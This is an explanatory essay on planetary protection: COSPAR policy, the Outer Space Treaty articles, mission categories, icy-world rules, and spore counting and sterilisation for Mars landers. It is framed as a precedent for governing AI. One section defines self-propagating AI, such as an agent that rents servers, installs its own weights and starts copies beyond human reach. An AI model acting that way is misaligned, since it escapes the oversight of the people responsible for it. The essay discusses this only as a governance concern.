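# Planetary protection rules as a precedent for governing self-propagating AI beyond human reach

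## What planetary protection is and why it is compared with control of AI

Planetary protection is the rules and practices that limit the transfer of life and organic material between Earth and other worlds. Space agencies apply it when they choose a spacecraft's route, build and clean the craft, and plan what it will bring back to Earth. The idea dates from the late 1950s and has been backed by a treaty since 1967. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the policy that the agencies follow. The rules are relevant to artificial intelligence only because they try to limit, in advance, something that could multiply where nobody could go and remove it.

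### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth organisms or organic material to another world. Suppose a few bacteria from technicians' skin settle in a joint of a Mars lander during assembly. The lander crashes, the joint breaks open, and the bacteria fall into soil where salty water forms for part of the day. If they grow there, a later mission looking for Martian life may find their descendants.

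Backward contamination is the reverse, and the Moon landings were the first practical case. NASA, the US space agency, prepared to quarantine the astronauts and their samples. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought the precautions misled people. He wrote that the whole plan for bringing a man back rested on the conclusion that there was no risk, and that no quarantine could have coped with a real one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) that scientists who later studied the lunar material found no threat to health or the environment. Missions that bring back Moon rock therefore no longer face restrictions on return, but missions that bring back Martian samples do.

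Through planetary protection, COSPAR aims to avoid compromising the study of life's origin and chemical beginnings, and to protect Earth from whatever a returning spacecraft might carry. It does not aim to protect the Moon or the planets for their own sake.

Living cells can multiply after they reach Mars, so the number that arrives is a poor guide to how many there will be later. Most pollution does not grow this way; a kilogram of spilled fuel remains a kilogram at most. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) considers a single Earth microbe that divides only once a month on Mars, with nothing to limit its growth. By the paper's calculation, Martian soil would hold a microbial population comparable to Earth's in less than a decade. A hundred monthly doublings turn one cell into 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰. Starting with a thousand cells would bring the same total forward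 by only about ten months. Cleaning a spacecraft therefore helps mainly by lowering the chance that any cell reaches a place where it can grow.

Sagan and his co-authors offered the calculation as an illustration, since real microbes run out of warmth, water and food. They were answering Horowitz and colleagues, who thought Earth microbes had a negligible chance of growing on Mars, and later opinion moved much closer to Horowitz's view. In 1992 the US National Research Council judged that chance too small to matter, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*. The council still wanted clean landers, because stray Earth microbes could spoil a test for Martian life even if they never divided. In its current policy, COSPAR (2026) also rates the probability of Earth microbes spreading on other worlds as extremely low, but allows that there may be pockets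 where they could grow.

The precautions remain in place despite such low odds because a mistake would be permanent. Lederberg and Cowie (1958), in *Moondust*, pointed out that rockets of the day could already hit the Moon but could not bring anything back, so people could spoil the evidence years before they could collect it. Meltzer writes in *When Biospheres Collide*, NASA's history of its own programmes, that microbes founding colonies on another planet would alter it irrevocably.

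### The two treaty articles

The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1966. States began signing it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October that year. It now has 118 parties, according to *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars*. Two of its articles are relevant here, and both appear in the United Nations (2002) collection of space treaties.

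Article IX requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from matter brought back from space. Where necessary, they must adopt "appropriate measures" to that end. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful exploration, it must consult internationally before going ahead. Another state with the same concern may request consultation, but the article does not let it forbid the activity. The treaty does not define "harmful contamination" or provide a numerical limit, a test or a list of worlds that need care.

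Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private missions need authorisation and "continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. A government's duties under Article IX therefore also cover a probe that one of its companies sends to Mars. When the National Academies reviewed the subject in 2018, no private mission had yet raised a planetary protection concern, so states had half a century of practice with their own agencies but almost none with companies.

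### Who does what

The treaty binds states, but they have left the science to COSPAR, whose members in 2017 were 43 national scientific organisations and 13 international scientific unions. COSPAR publishes the planetary protection policy as a voluntary standard that helps states comply with Article IX, and it has no power to stop a launch.

COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection does this work. About half of its appointed members represent space agencies or other authorities responsible for complying with the treaty, and about half are independent scientists. The chair and two vice-chairs may not represent any such authority. The Panel reviews new peer-reviewed research and proposes changes to the policy, which take effect only after the COSPAR Bureau validates them. On request, it also reviews how strictly the policy should treat a particular mission. The organisation that runs the mission,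 not the Panel, decides how to clean the spacecraft, and the responsible national or international authority then certifies the result.

Space agencies turn the voluntary policy into binding rules. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), for example, made compliance mandatory for the agency's employees. NASA also requires foreign agencies that use its assets to follow COSPAR's guidance, which gives that guidance some force outside the United States.

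The agencies also influence COSPAR. The National Academies found that NASA's science and policy were the basis for practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines, and COSPAR often adopted a rule a year or two after NASA did. So the United States, which dominated planetary exploration, largely wrote the rules for it, and the agencies that must follow those rules help revise them. This has kept the policy close to what engineers can do, but the system also developed around a few government agencies that shared the goal of good science.

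### From 1956 to 2026

The International Astronautical Federation discussed concerns about contamination at a meeting in Rome in 1956, a year before the first satellite. The US National Academy of Sciences soon took up the problem and asked the International Council of Scientific Unions for help. The 2018 review dates this to 1957, while a National Academies timeline dates the academy's resolution to February 1958. The council formed a committee on contamination in 1958, accepted the committee's proposal for a code of conduct, and founded COSPAR that October. The Ranger missions to the Moon, which began in 1961, were the first to use the code, according to *Planetary protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, 2023), a review by members of the Panel.

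In May 1964, COSPAR set numerical limits on the risk of contaminating other planets. A craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. An unsterilised craft meant only to fly past or orbit should have no more than a 3 in 100,000 chance of crashing there by accident. COSPAR also asked for all practical steps to keep Mars free of Earth life until scientists had searched it properly. The resolution was a scientific recommendation. Three years later, the Outer Space Treaty made the general aim law but left out the figures.

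The hardest practical test was Viking, the two orbiters and two landers that NASA launched to Mars in the mid-1970s. NASA cleaned the landers and then sterilised them with dry heat, and today's limits for Mars landers are still based on the levels of microbial contamination it reached before and after the heat treatment. Viking also returned the first substantial measurements from the Martian surface, which showed how little had been known about it. According to the National Academies, estimates made between 1964 and 1978 of the chance that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars differed by a factor of up to ten billion, which made it hard to defend a policy based on multiplying such estimates. NASA proposed a replacement in 1982, and in 1984 COSPAR adopted mission categories, which set precautions according to the destination and type of mission.

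COSPAR still uses the categories and revises the details as knowledge changes. The 2021 version of the policy separated Moon missions that land near the poles or in permanently shadowed craters from other Moon missions. The 2024 version, which the Bureau validated that March, reorganised the text and postponed changes for the outer solar system until the science had passed review. Those changes appear in the current version, which the Bureau approved on 7 November 2025 and COSPAR published in January 2026. It treats round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice as a single class, "Icy Worlds", and places missions to them under strict categories unless the mission team can justify a lower one. The trigger for concern is now a temperature above −28 °C instead of the presence of water, because no known Earth organism can replicate in anything colder.

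### The terms on the AI side

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Developers feed examples to a very large mathematical function, and an automatic procedure adjusts the function to improve its outputs. The models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Copying leaves the original intact, and the copy works exactly as well. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on guarded servers and let customers send requests to the model.

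An agent is an AI model set up to take actions in a computer system over many steps. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next command. An agent's abilities therefore depend on its permissions as well as its weights. For example, an agent with a payment account and permission to rent servers can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot.

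A self-propagating AI is an AI system that can start new working copies or members without a person deciding on each one. For example, an agent might rent a server, install the model's weights there and start a second agent that can do the same. A system isn't self-propagating just because it has a thousand copies, if an engineer started them all by hand. "Members" covers a looser case, in which an agent recruits new agents that run on some other model. Researchers already test models for the skills involved.

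A place is beyond human reach if people could not observe an AI system there, trace it to an owner or stop it. This does not depend on distance. A rover on Mars is within reach if it obeys its controllers, while a hijacked computer in the next street may be beyond reach if nobody knows what it is running.

Both fields face the question of whether rules applied before departure can govern something that may multiply where nobody can follow it. Engineers can count and kill the microbes on a lander in a cleanroom, but not after launch. Similarly, an AI developer can test a model, guard its weights and restrict an agent's permissions while the system runs on machines the developer controls, but not once copies run beyond reach. In both cases, the last dependable time to apply a rule is before departure, and the possible harm grows afterwards without anyone adding to it. Planetary protection has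 one advantage, because most of Mars would kill an Earth bacterium, whereas the world's computers are built to run software.

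## Harmful contamination: what is protected, where and for how long

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty does not define what a contaminant must harm for a state to have broken the rule. It could be the Martian ground, any organisms living in it, another country's mission, or later scientific research. COSPAR is concerned mainly with the research, and in its 2026 policy it aims to limit contamination that "could be harmful for understanding" how life and its chemistry began and developed.

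In 2017 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space noted COSPAR's role in guiding compliance with Article IX. Space agencies have for decades treated "harmful contamination" as biological and organic contamination. Because COSPAR's policy is voluntary, a government could still argue for a wider or narrower meaning.

### Four contaminants compared

Suppose a Mars lander leaves behind a smear of glue. The glue is organic material, which COSPAR defines as any carbon compound apart from a few simple kinds, such as carbonates and carbon dioxide. Glue cannot multiply, and COSPAR does not forbid it, but a later instrument might detect it and a researcher might mistake it for Martian chemistry. Mission teams list the organic materials they carry in amounts above a kilogram so that later researchers can check their findings against the list.

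The dead bacterium raises the same problem in a worse form, because its proteins and DNA are just what many life-seeking instruments look for. *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* warns that researchers could mistake Earth organisms and organic molecules for signs of life. Yet COSPAR counts only viable organisms as bioburden, so an engineer who heats a lander until every cell dies reduces the bioburden to zero but leaves the cells' remains in place. COSPAR deals with those remains through its definition of a false positive, which covers any unwanted organic contamination that gets into the sampling process. A false positive in a returned sample could keep the sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission.

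A dormant spore counts towards the bioburden because it is still viable. The harm it could do depends on where it lands. It will probably die on a dry plain under strong ultraviolet light, but it might germinate and divide in damp, salty soil.

A growing colony could spread to places the lander never touched, and a later mission might struggle to tell its descendants from native life. COSPAR defines a "biological inoculation event" as the introduction of a viable organism to an environment where it could replicate, so the event occurs on arrival, before the organism first divides. This is sensible because nobody would be there to observe the growth.

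Under these definitions, a lander can contaminate Mars even if it is sterile. The rules also allow a lander to carry several hundred thousand live spores if it stays away from places where the spores could grow.

### Where Earth life could grow

COSPAR pairs its −28 °C limit for growth with a minimum water activity of 0.5. Water activity shows how much of the water in a material is available to living things. It is the water's vapour pressure in the material divided by the vapour pressure of pure water, so pure water has a value of 1 and very salty brine a much lower one. An environment has to be above both limits at the same time. Some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40 °C but are uninhabitable because their water activity is so low.

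Both limits include a safety margin. According to Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, the coldest growth then reported was that of a permafrost bacterium at −15 °C. Its population took about 40 days to double, even in a rich laboratory medium.

COSPAR first used the limits to define special regions on Mars. A special region is one where Earth organisms are likely to replicate, or one with a high potential for living Martian organisms. COSPAR currently identifies no region on the second basis, because nobody knows what conditions Martian organisms would need. A spacecraft can also create a special region, for instance if warm hardware melts buried ice, and COSPAR wants mission teams to assess that possibility case by case. Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) later proposed applying the same limits throughout the policy, as part of the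 work that led to the new rules for icy worlds.

### How the policy sorts missions

The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and by what the spacecraft will do there, so the requirements for an orbiter and a lander sent to the same planet can differ.

| Category | Missions | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any outbound mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io and some asteroids | Basic documentation |
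| II | Any outbound mission to a body of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling research, such as Venus, the Moon, comets and the giant planets | A short plan, and reports on the flight and on where the craft ended up |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | A limit on accidental impact or on bioburden, and assembly in a cleanroom |
| IV | Landers and probes to Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Bioburden counts and cleaning, with sterilisation of some parts where necessary |
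| V | Any mission that brings material back to Earth or the Moon, in addition to its outbound category | Containment or sterilisation, if COSPAR's criteria make the return "restricted" |

The boundary between Category II and the stricter Categories III and IV depends on whether the chance of spoiling research is "remote" or "significant". COSPAR calls the chance "remote" if the body has nowhere Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or if they are very unlikely to reach such a place. A "significant" chance requires a place where contamination could corrupt the evidence and a plausible way for it to get there.

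On the Moon, where nobody expects microbes to grow, the rules protect the chemical record. Orbiters need only the basic Category II documents. Category IIa covers landings away from the poles and permanently shadowed areas, and requires a list of the volatile organic material, propellant residues and exhaust products that the craft leaves or releases. Category IIb covers landings in permanently shadowed areas or near the poles, in particular south of 79°S or north of 86°N. These missions must provide a complete organic inventory that includes any smaller payloads they carry for others.

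Mars landers fall into three categories. Category IVa covers those without instruments to look for living Martian organisms, and IVb covers those with such instruments. IVc covers any lander or rover that enters a special region, whatever instruments it carries. Both IVb and IVc set a surface spore limit ten thousand times lower than IVa's. The IVb limit is there to keep a mission from detecting its own contamination, so the team may limit the extra cleaning to the equipment that collects and analyses samples. Because IVc protects the special region itself, everything that touches the region has to be clean, and a craft that lands inside one must meet the limit as a whole.

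According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, the drill on Europe's ExoMars rover and every other part that could touch a sample must be sterile and organically clean under Category IVb, while the rest of the rover needs to meet only Category IVa. The rover therefore cannot enter a special region. To let it enter one, the team would have to sterilise the complete lander and rover, as NASA did with Viking.

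Under Category V, a return to Earth is unrestricted if scientists agree that the body has no native life. For small bodies and icy worlds, COSPAR asks six questions, such as whether the evidence shows that liquid water was never present, or that similar material already reaches Earth naturally in meteorites. The return is restricted only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain". In that case the returning craft must not crash, and anything that touched the other world must be sterile or sealed. If the seal may have failed and the team cannot sterilise the sample, the spacecraft must not return to Earth or the Moon. The rule includes the Moon so that people can keep travelling between it and Earth without quarantine. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, notes that every sample-return mission up to then had been unrestricted.

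### Fifty years and a thousand years

COSPAR sets a limited period of biological exploration, during which contamination control is a leading concern so that scientists can study a body in its native state. For Mars, this period is 50 years from each launch; for icy worlds, it is 1,000 years from the start of the 21st century.

COSPAR attributes the difference to the expected number of missions. Spacecraft go to Mars often, so COSPAR assumes that researchers will have made their first biological survey within decades, whereas centuries may pass between visits to a moon of Saturn. The Martian period also restarts with every launch. Viking's 50 years ran out in 2025, but a lander launched that year would have to meet its limits until 2075. The icy-worlds period ends around the year 3000 for every mission.

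The periods are planning assumptions, and contamination doesn't become harmless just because they end. A colony that started growing in year 49 would still be there in year 51. If Mars exploration goes more slowly than COSPAR expects, the protection could end before the science is done.

### Icy worlds and the case of Ganymede

Many moons and dwarf planets in the outer solar system have a shell of ice, and some probably have an ocean underneath. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) describes their cold surfaces as a natural barrier between microbes on a spacecraft and the warmer interior. A microbe that lands on the ice can contaminate the ocean only if something carries it down, so the risk depends largely on how fast material moves through the shell.

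Before 2026, COSPAR applied the strict categories to only two of these bodies, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. Others had a provisional Category II that required extra analysis, and some had no classification. COSPAR now lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds, and a mission to any of them starts in Category III or IV. To move down to Category II, the team must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than −28 °C within the 1,000 years. It has to consider the chance of hitting the body or a neighbouring moon, assume the worst angle and speed of impact, and estimate how long the ice would take to carry debris down to somewhere that warm. A brief melt caused by the crash does not count unless it opens a path to deeper, warmer places.

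In a 2013 study for the European Space Agency's JUICE mission, Grasset and colleagues examined how material moves through the ice of Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon. They found that, across a range of impact conditions, debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than the limit. That is seven times the protection period, and COSPAR cites the study as an example of an analysis that supports Category II. If COSPAR had chosen a period of 10,000 years, the 7,000-year minimum would not have been enough to clear the mission.

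JUICE left Earth in April 2023 and should enter orbit around Ganymede in October 2034. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (Witasse, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) expects the spacecraft to crash uncontrolled into the moon's surface at the end of the mission, and reports that this complies with the rules. The new default does not apply to spacecraft already on their way, but the possibility of a change had worried the team. Team member Vallat said in a Space.com article, *How the risk of biological contamination could complicate the fate*, that a move to Category III would make the team investigate the effect on the disposal plan. One possible solution was to aim for an old highland region where the ice is thicker.

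The same spacecraft has stricter duties at Europa, which it will pass twice in July 2032. Shallow pockets of water and possible plumes make it very hard to show that Europa's interior is out of reach, so those flybys come under Category III. The JUICE team kept the chance of a crash low enough instead of estimating how many microbes would survive one. Witasse and colleagues describe two calculations. One covers the risk that an accident just before a flyby, such as the craft entering safe mode, leads to a collision. The other covers the risk that a dead, drifting spacecraft hits Europa within 1,000 years. The combined risk was less than 1 in 10,000.

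### Galileo and Cassini

NASA dealt with this danger when two earlier missions ended. The Galileo spacecraft had orbited Jupiter since December 1995, and a derelict craft might eventually have hit Europa. In September 2003, controllers destroyed it by sending it into Jupiter's atmosphere at more than 48 kilometres per second. In September 2017, controllers likewise sent Cassini, which had orbited Saturn since 2004, into Saturn's atmosphere. They used the last of its propellant to keep it from ever hitting Enceladus or Titan.

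Jupiter and Saturn were acceptable places to dispose of a spacecraft because both are Category II bodies, where Earth life has almost no chance of growing. Controllers had to dispose of each spacecraft while they could still steer it, since it could have drifted into a moon once they lost control. JUICE will not have this option because it will be in orbit around Ganymede and has to come down there.

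### Is Mars overprotected?

In *The overprotection of Mars* (2013), Fairén and Schulze-Makuch argued that costly sterilisation was holding back the search for living organisms on Mars. Impacts have been throwing rocks from Earth into space for billions of years, and some of those rocks have probably carried microbes to Mars. Several spacecraft have also landed or crashed there without full sterilisation. They reasoned that if Earth life can survive on Mars, it has most likely settled there already, and that cleaning a lander protects nothing if Earth life cannot survive there.

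The argument was also about money. Fairén estimated that more than a tenth of Viking's billion-dollar budget went to planetary protection. He told Scientific American, in *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*, that such procedures could easily double the cost of a mission dedicated to finding life.

Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and John Rummel, then chair of COSPAR's Panel, published a reply in the same journal. *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), a news article on the dispute, quotes both sides. Conley and Rummel wrote that the expense is a good objection only if the goal is not worth the money. Rummel added that the critics had not explained what astrobiology would gain from taking Earth organisms to places where they could grow. Engineers had already shown with Viking that they could sterilise a lander, so he wanted investment to make the process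 cheaper.

The meteorite argument has two weaknesses. First, a microbe that arrived inside a rock may have died where it fell, thousands of kilometres from the nearest damp soil. Fairén and colleagues themselves argued in 2017 that any contamination so far must have been very limited in space and time, which leaves plenty of uncontaminated ground to protect. Second, the argument covers only growth, but dead cells and organic residue can cause a false detection of life even on a planet where nothing from Earth can live. Fairén partly accepted this in 2013, when he said that missions looking for life might still need some sterilisation to prevent false positives.

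By 2017 the critics were putting more weight on timing. Astronauts will bring trillions of microbes to Mars, and no habitat can keep all of them in. Fairén and colleagues wanted rovers to search the special regions before that happened, with no more cleaning than Curiosity had received. Curiosity had not been allowed to sample nearby dark streaks on slopes that might have contained brine, and ExoMars could look for life everywhere except where it was most likely to be. (*Habitability on Early Mars* takes a different view of ExoMars, whose main targets are traces of ancient life that do not require a special region.)

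They also thought that scientists could now recognise an Earth microbe. NASA and others have catalogued the bacteria in their cleanrooms, so a close genetic match in a Martian sample would point to contamination. Contamination would also spread slowly, they argued. Bacteria in the ice of Antarctic lakes take about two and a half years to double, and at that rate 100 cells would become about 100 million in 50 years. At 5,000 cells per gram, that many cells would occupy only about 20 kilograms of soil, not the square kilometre given in the paper. The corrected figure strengthens the critics' case for slow spread, but it also means that contamination would be harder to detect.

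Rummel and Conley answered that Martian life might have no DNA or RNA to compare. They also pointed out that an instrument on Curiosity had already picked up enough contamination from Earth to hide possible signals from Mars. When the pair remarked that nobody had yet confirmed a special region on Mars, Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2018) replied in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* by asking what the rules were protecting. But confirmation would probably require a visit, and a contaminated rover could spoil the site, so it is reasonable to take care with candidates.

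The critics have had some success. In Air & Space Magazine's *Planetary Protection Rules for Mars Could be Relaxed*, Schulze-Makuch wrote that a later National Academies panel had reached conclusions consistent with the 2013 commentary. The critics would still keep the rules on material returning to Earth. COSPAR accepts that crewed missions cannot be fully closed systems but says the goals of protection should not be relaxed for them. Both sides want to find out whether Mars has life, but they disagree about whether a moderately clean robot would help or hinder the search.

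### Protecting a world for its own sake

Some philosophers think science is too narrow a reason for protection. Likavčan reviews several who compare other worlds with wilderness on Earth. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed planetary parks, partly because they thought such places have value apart from any human use. Woodruff Sullivan went further, arguing that people should do no physical or biological harm to any planetary body. In Sullivan's view, each world is a unique natural project that human interference can only spoil.

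These views would considerably change how long protection lasts and what it covers. A scientific reason for protecting Mars may no longer apply once researchers finish their work, but a world with value of its own would still have it after 50 or 1,000 years. Sullivan's principle would also raise doubts about a sterile mine on a lifeless asteroid, which COSPAR would place in Category I or II. It is hard to say how much physical change would count as harm, and Sullivan admits that the principle would not be easy to put into force.

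The chemical ingredients of life came to Earth from elsewhere in the solar system. Likavčan compares the solar system to a construction site that includes Earth and its life, and rejects the picture of space as an untouched wilderness. On this view, conserving a place is one option for the builders, and the choice calls for practical rules instead of absolute bans. Likavčan argues that people who shape other worlds also have a greater duty to think ahead, so the view does not give them permission to exploit those worlds.

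Terraforming, or deliberately making a planet more like Earth, has made the question more practical. *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) responds to recent, privately funded studies suggesting that metallic nanoparticles released into the atmosphere could warm the surface of Mars by at least 30 °C within a century. Such warming would melt or vaporise layered ice that records up to 30 million years of climate at the poles, and perhaps another 470 million years at middle latitudes. It could also destroy any native microbes living in or near the ice.

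COSPAR's detailed rules do not fit this case. Metal particles are neither alive nor organic, so a company could release them from a clean spacecraft without exceeding a spore limit or adding to the organic inventory. But the warming would do far more damage to research than a few bacteria, and it would bring more of the planet above −28 °C, where Earth microbes might grow. Koeppel and colleagues call this a gap in planetary protection. They think the treaty's clause on harmful interference with other states' exploration might apply, but that clause leads only to consultation.

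In August 2026, scientists at COSPAR's assembly in Florence began discussing how to define "harmful contamination" more clearly for Mars. Koeppel and colleagues want the Panel to set up a working group of planetary scientists, ethicists and lawyers to draft a policy on changing atmospheres and oceans and on destroying records in ice and rock. National regulators could then apply that policy when deciding whether to license a launch.

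## Sterilisation and the counting of spores

Engineers preparing a Mars lander work to a fixed limit on the number of bacterial spores it carries, even though lawyers still discuss what "harmful contamination" means. Some bacteria form spores, which are dormant cells with tough coats, when they run short of food or water. Spores can stay dormant for decades or even thousands of years.

For planetary protection, COSPAR defines a spore as any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows on a standard nutrient jelly within 72 hours at 32°C. COSPAR keeps this test because spores are hardy and resist dry heat, the main method of killing microbes on spacecraft.

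### From the cleanroom to the colony count

Technicians assemble the lander in a cleanroom, where filters remove particles from the air and staff often wipe surfaces with alcohol. Over 70% of the contamination comes from the staff themselves, according to the European Space Agency's *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026). They shed skin flakes and hairs that carry microbes, so they wear hoods, masks, gloves, boots and full coveralls.

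Before assembly, the team divides the permitted number of spores among the parts of the spacecraft. It usually holds back a fifth for accidents, so a rover with an allowance of 300,000 spores starts with 240,000. The plan must also allow for microbes that arrive later. During a vacuum test, for instance, air leaves the equipment and returns, which can move microbes from the inside to the outside. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich suggest assuming that this doubles the count. In their example, 62 square metres of hardware arrives with 18,600 spores and carries 67,704 after assembly and testing. Heat treatment then reduces the number to about 677.

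To check the actual number of spores, two people sample the hardware. One rubs a moist, sterile swab over a patch of 25 square centimetres three times, changing direction each time, while the other records and photographs the spot. For areas of a square metre or more, they use a polyester wipe. They also send the laboratory some swabs that have touched nothing, to show whether the handling introduced microbes.

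Technicians process the samples within 24 hours. They shake the microbes into liquid and hold it at 80°C for 15 minutes. This heat shock kills most growing cells but leaves the spores. The technicians then cool the liquid quickly, spread it on plates of nutrient jelly and keep the plates at 32°C. A spore that can grow there forms a visible colony, and the technicians make their final count after 72 hours.

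A swab picks up about 45% of the spores on its patch, and the technicians culture only 80% of the liquid, so each colony represents 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.8), or about 2.8 spores. On such a small patch, a single colony is equivalent to about 1,100 spores per square metre, well over the limit. A single swab is therefore almost useless, so teams pool results from many samples taken from hardware with the same history.

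*Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices used in planetary protection* explains that budgets and schedules keep engineers from sampling a spacecraft's whole surface. The ExoMars teams generally sampled between an eighth and a fifth of it and estimated the spore count on the rest. Some parts cannot be sampled because water could short-circuit electronics or damage the coating on a lens. The team assumes a cautious standard value for those parts, such as 10,000 spores per square metre in an ordinary cleanroom.

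### The limits for Mars

COSPAR sets the following limits for landers:

| Measure | Most allowed |
|---|---|
| All spores on or in the spacecraft on Mars | 500,000 |
| Spores on its surfaces | 300,000 |
| Average density on its surfaces | 300 per square metre |
| Surface spores, for life detection or entry to a special region | 30 |

The total includes spores trapped between bolted parts or sealed inside paint, glue and foam, because a crash could release them. If a mission's crash could contaminate a special region, ESA also lowers the limit on this total to 15,030 spores.

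The limits of 300,000 and 300 come from more than 2,000 samples that NASA took from the Viking landers before sterilisation. COSPAR describes these limits as the result of attempts over the years to keep the chance of growth on Mars to 1 in 10,000.

The limit of 30 spores follows from the other figures. A lander with 1,000 square metres of surface and an average of 300 spores per square metre carries 300,000 spores, which is exactly the surface limit. A ten-thousandfold reduction leaves 30.

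Nobody could confirm that result with swabs. Thirty spores on 1,000 square metres is 0.03 per square metre, and at that density a technician would need about 37,000 swabs to expect a single colony. Engineers instead count the spores before treatment and divide by the treatment's known reduction factor. ESA takes no samples after heating. Compliance with the strictest limit on Mars landers is therefore calculated, and the calculation depends on how well laboratory tests predict what heat does to the microbes on a real spacecraft.

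### Heat, and why engineers count in powers of ten

Engineers describe the strength of a treatment by its D-value, the time it takes to kill 90% of a test organism under stated conditions. Suppose a part carries a million spores and the D-value is 30 minutes. After half an hour 100,000 are alive, after an hour 10,000, and after an hour and a half 1,000. If N₀ is the starting number, the number left after time t is

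N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Each interval of treatment kills the same share of the surviving spores, so engineers measure the reduction in powers of ten. They call a thousandfold reduction "log 3" and a ten-thousandfold reduction "log 4".

The formula never gives zero. A result below one expresses a probability, so an average of 0.01 spores per part means that about one part in a hundred still carries a spore. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich point out that people in the field often say "sterilisation" when they mean a reduction of this kind.

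ESA's tables give a D-value of about 155 minutes for dry surfaces at 110°C and 30 minutes at 125°C. The D-value is twice as long between bolted parts, where trapped moisture protects microbes from drying out, and ten times as long inside solid materials. A thousandfold reduction inside a carbon-fibre panel at 125°C therefore takes three D-values of 300 minutes each, or 15 hours.

The simple rule stops working for larger reductions, because a few microbes are much harder to kill than the rest. Under that rule, a ten-thousandfold reduction on a dry surface at 125°C would take two hours, but ESA requires 35.4 hours. One strain found in the cleanrooms during Viking's assembly forms spores about thirty times more resistant to dry heat than those of the usual test species. ESA also does not let teams combine the reductions from separate treatments, so a thousandfold reduction followed by another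 does not count as a millionfold one. The survivors of the first treatment are likely to include the toughest spores, which would also be hard to kill with the second.

Heat can also damage the spacecraft. *Bacterial and fungal bioburden reduction on material surfaces using various sterilization techniques* describes dry heat as the standard method since Viking, but unsuitable for heat-sensitive electronics. Metals that withstand heat individually may distort when bolted together because they expand by different amounts. ESA's early studies suggest that heating can also weaken the solder on circuit boards in ways an inspector may not see, and that cracks can spread later as the temperature rises and falls.

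Hydrogen peroxide vapour is gentler on some of these parts and much faster. Its D-value combines concentration with time. At 1.1 milligrams per litre, the vapour kills 90% of surface microbes in about three minutes, and a ten-thousandfold reduction takes about 12 minutes. The vapour cannot reach microbes inside solid materials. It also oxidises silver, can make seals brittle, and turns some dry lubricants into compounds that increase friction. Engineers place packets of hardy test spores in hard-to-reach corners to check that enough vapour reaches them.

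Cleaned hardware has to stay clean until launch, so teams protect it with sealed bags, filters and portable tents, and move it in special containers. Opening a sealed part too early can undo the cleaning, a problem that arose with the drill bits on NASA's Curiosity rover.

### Viking and Perseverance

Viking's engineers cleaned and sampled each lander, sealed it in a protective casing called a bioshield, and heated the sealed assembly. According to the National Academies Press, every part reached at least 111.7°C for 30 hours, and much of the lander was hotter for longer. NASA credited the treatment with a ten-thousandfold reduction in spores, which it estimated from the heat resistance of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*.

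ESA's current table requires nearly 53 hours at 112°C for the same credit. The coldest parts of Viking may therefore have carried more surviving spores than the official figure implies, although the hotter parts probably carried fewer.

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in February 2021, looks for traces of ancient life and stays out of special regions, so NASA did not have to sterilise all of it. *Mars 2020 Mission Planetary Protection Implementation and Lessons Learned* (Cooper, Shirey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team chose a treatment for each part. The honeycomb panels of the protective shell spent 48 hours at 177°C or more while their glue cured, and were credited with a millionfold reduction in spores. The parachute spent five hours at 125°C, for a thousandfold reduction. The cruise stage, which carried the rover through space, needed no such treatment because the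 heat of entering the Martian atmosphere would sterilise it.

The sampling equipment had to be much cleaner, since scientists hope to study the rocks it collects on Earth. Technicians baked the sample tubes at about 125°C for 89 hours and heated the assembly that stores them at 150°C for 29 hours. They assembled the equipment in a cleanroom inside another cleanroom and installed the critical parts shortly before launch. A door on the rover's belly kept these parts covered until after landing, according to NASA JPL's *Biological Cleanliness*.

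Cooper and colleagues report 11,601 swabs and 2,543 wipes for Perseverance, compared with 3,472 and 1,283 for Curiosity. Fewer than half of the Perseverance samples came from parts of the spacecraft that counted towards the limits. Most of the others were checks on cleanrooms and equipment.

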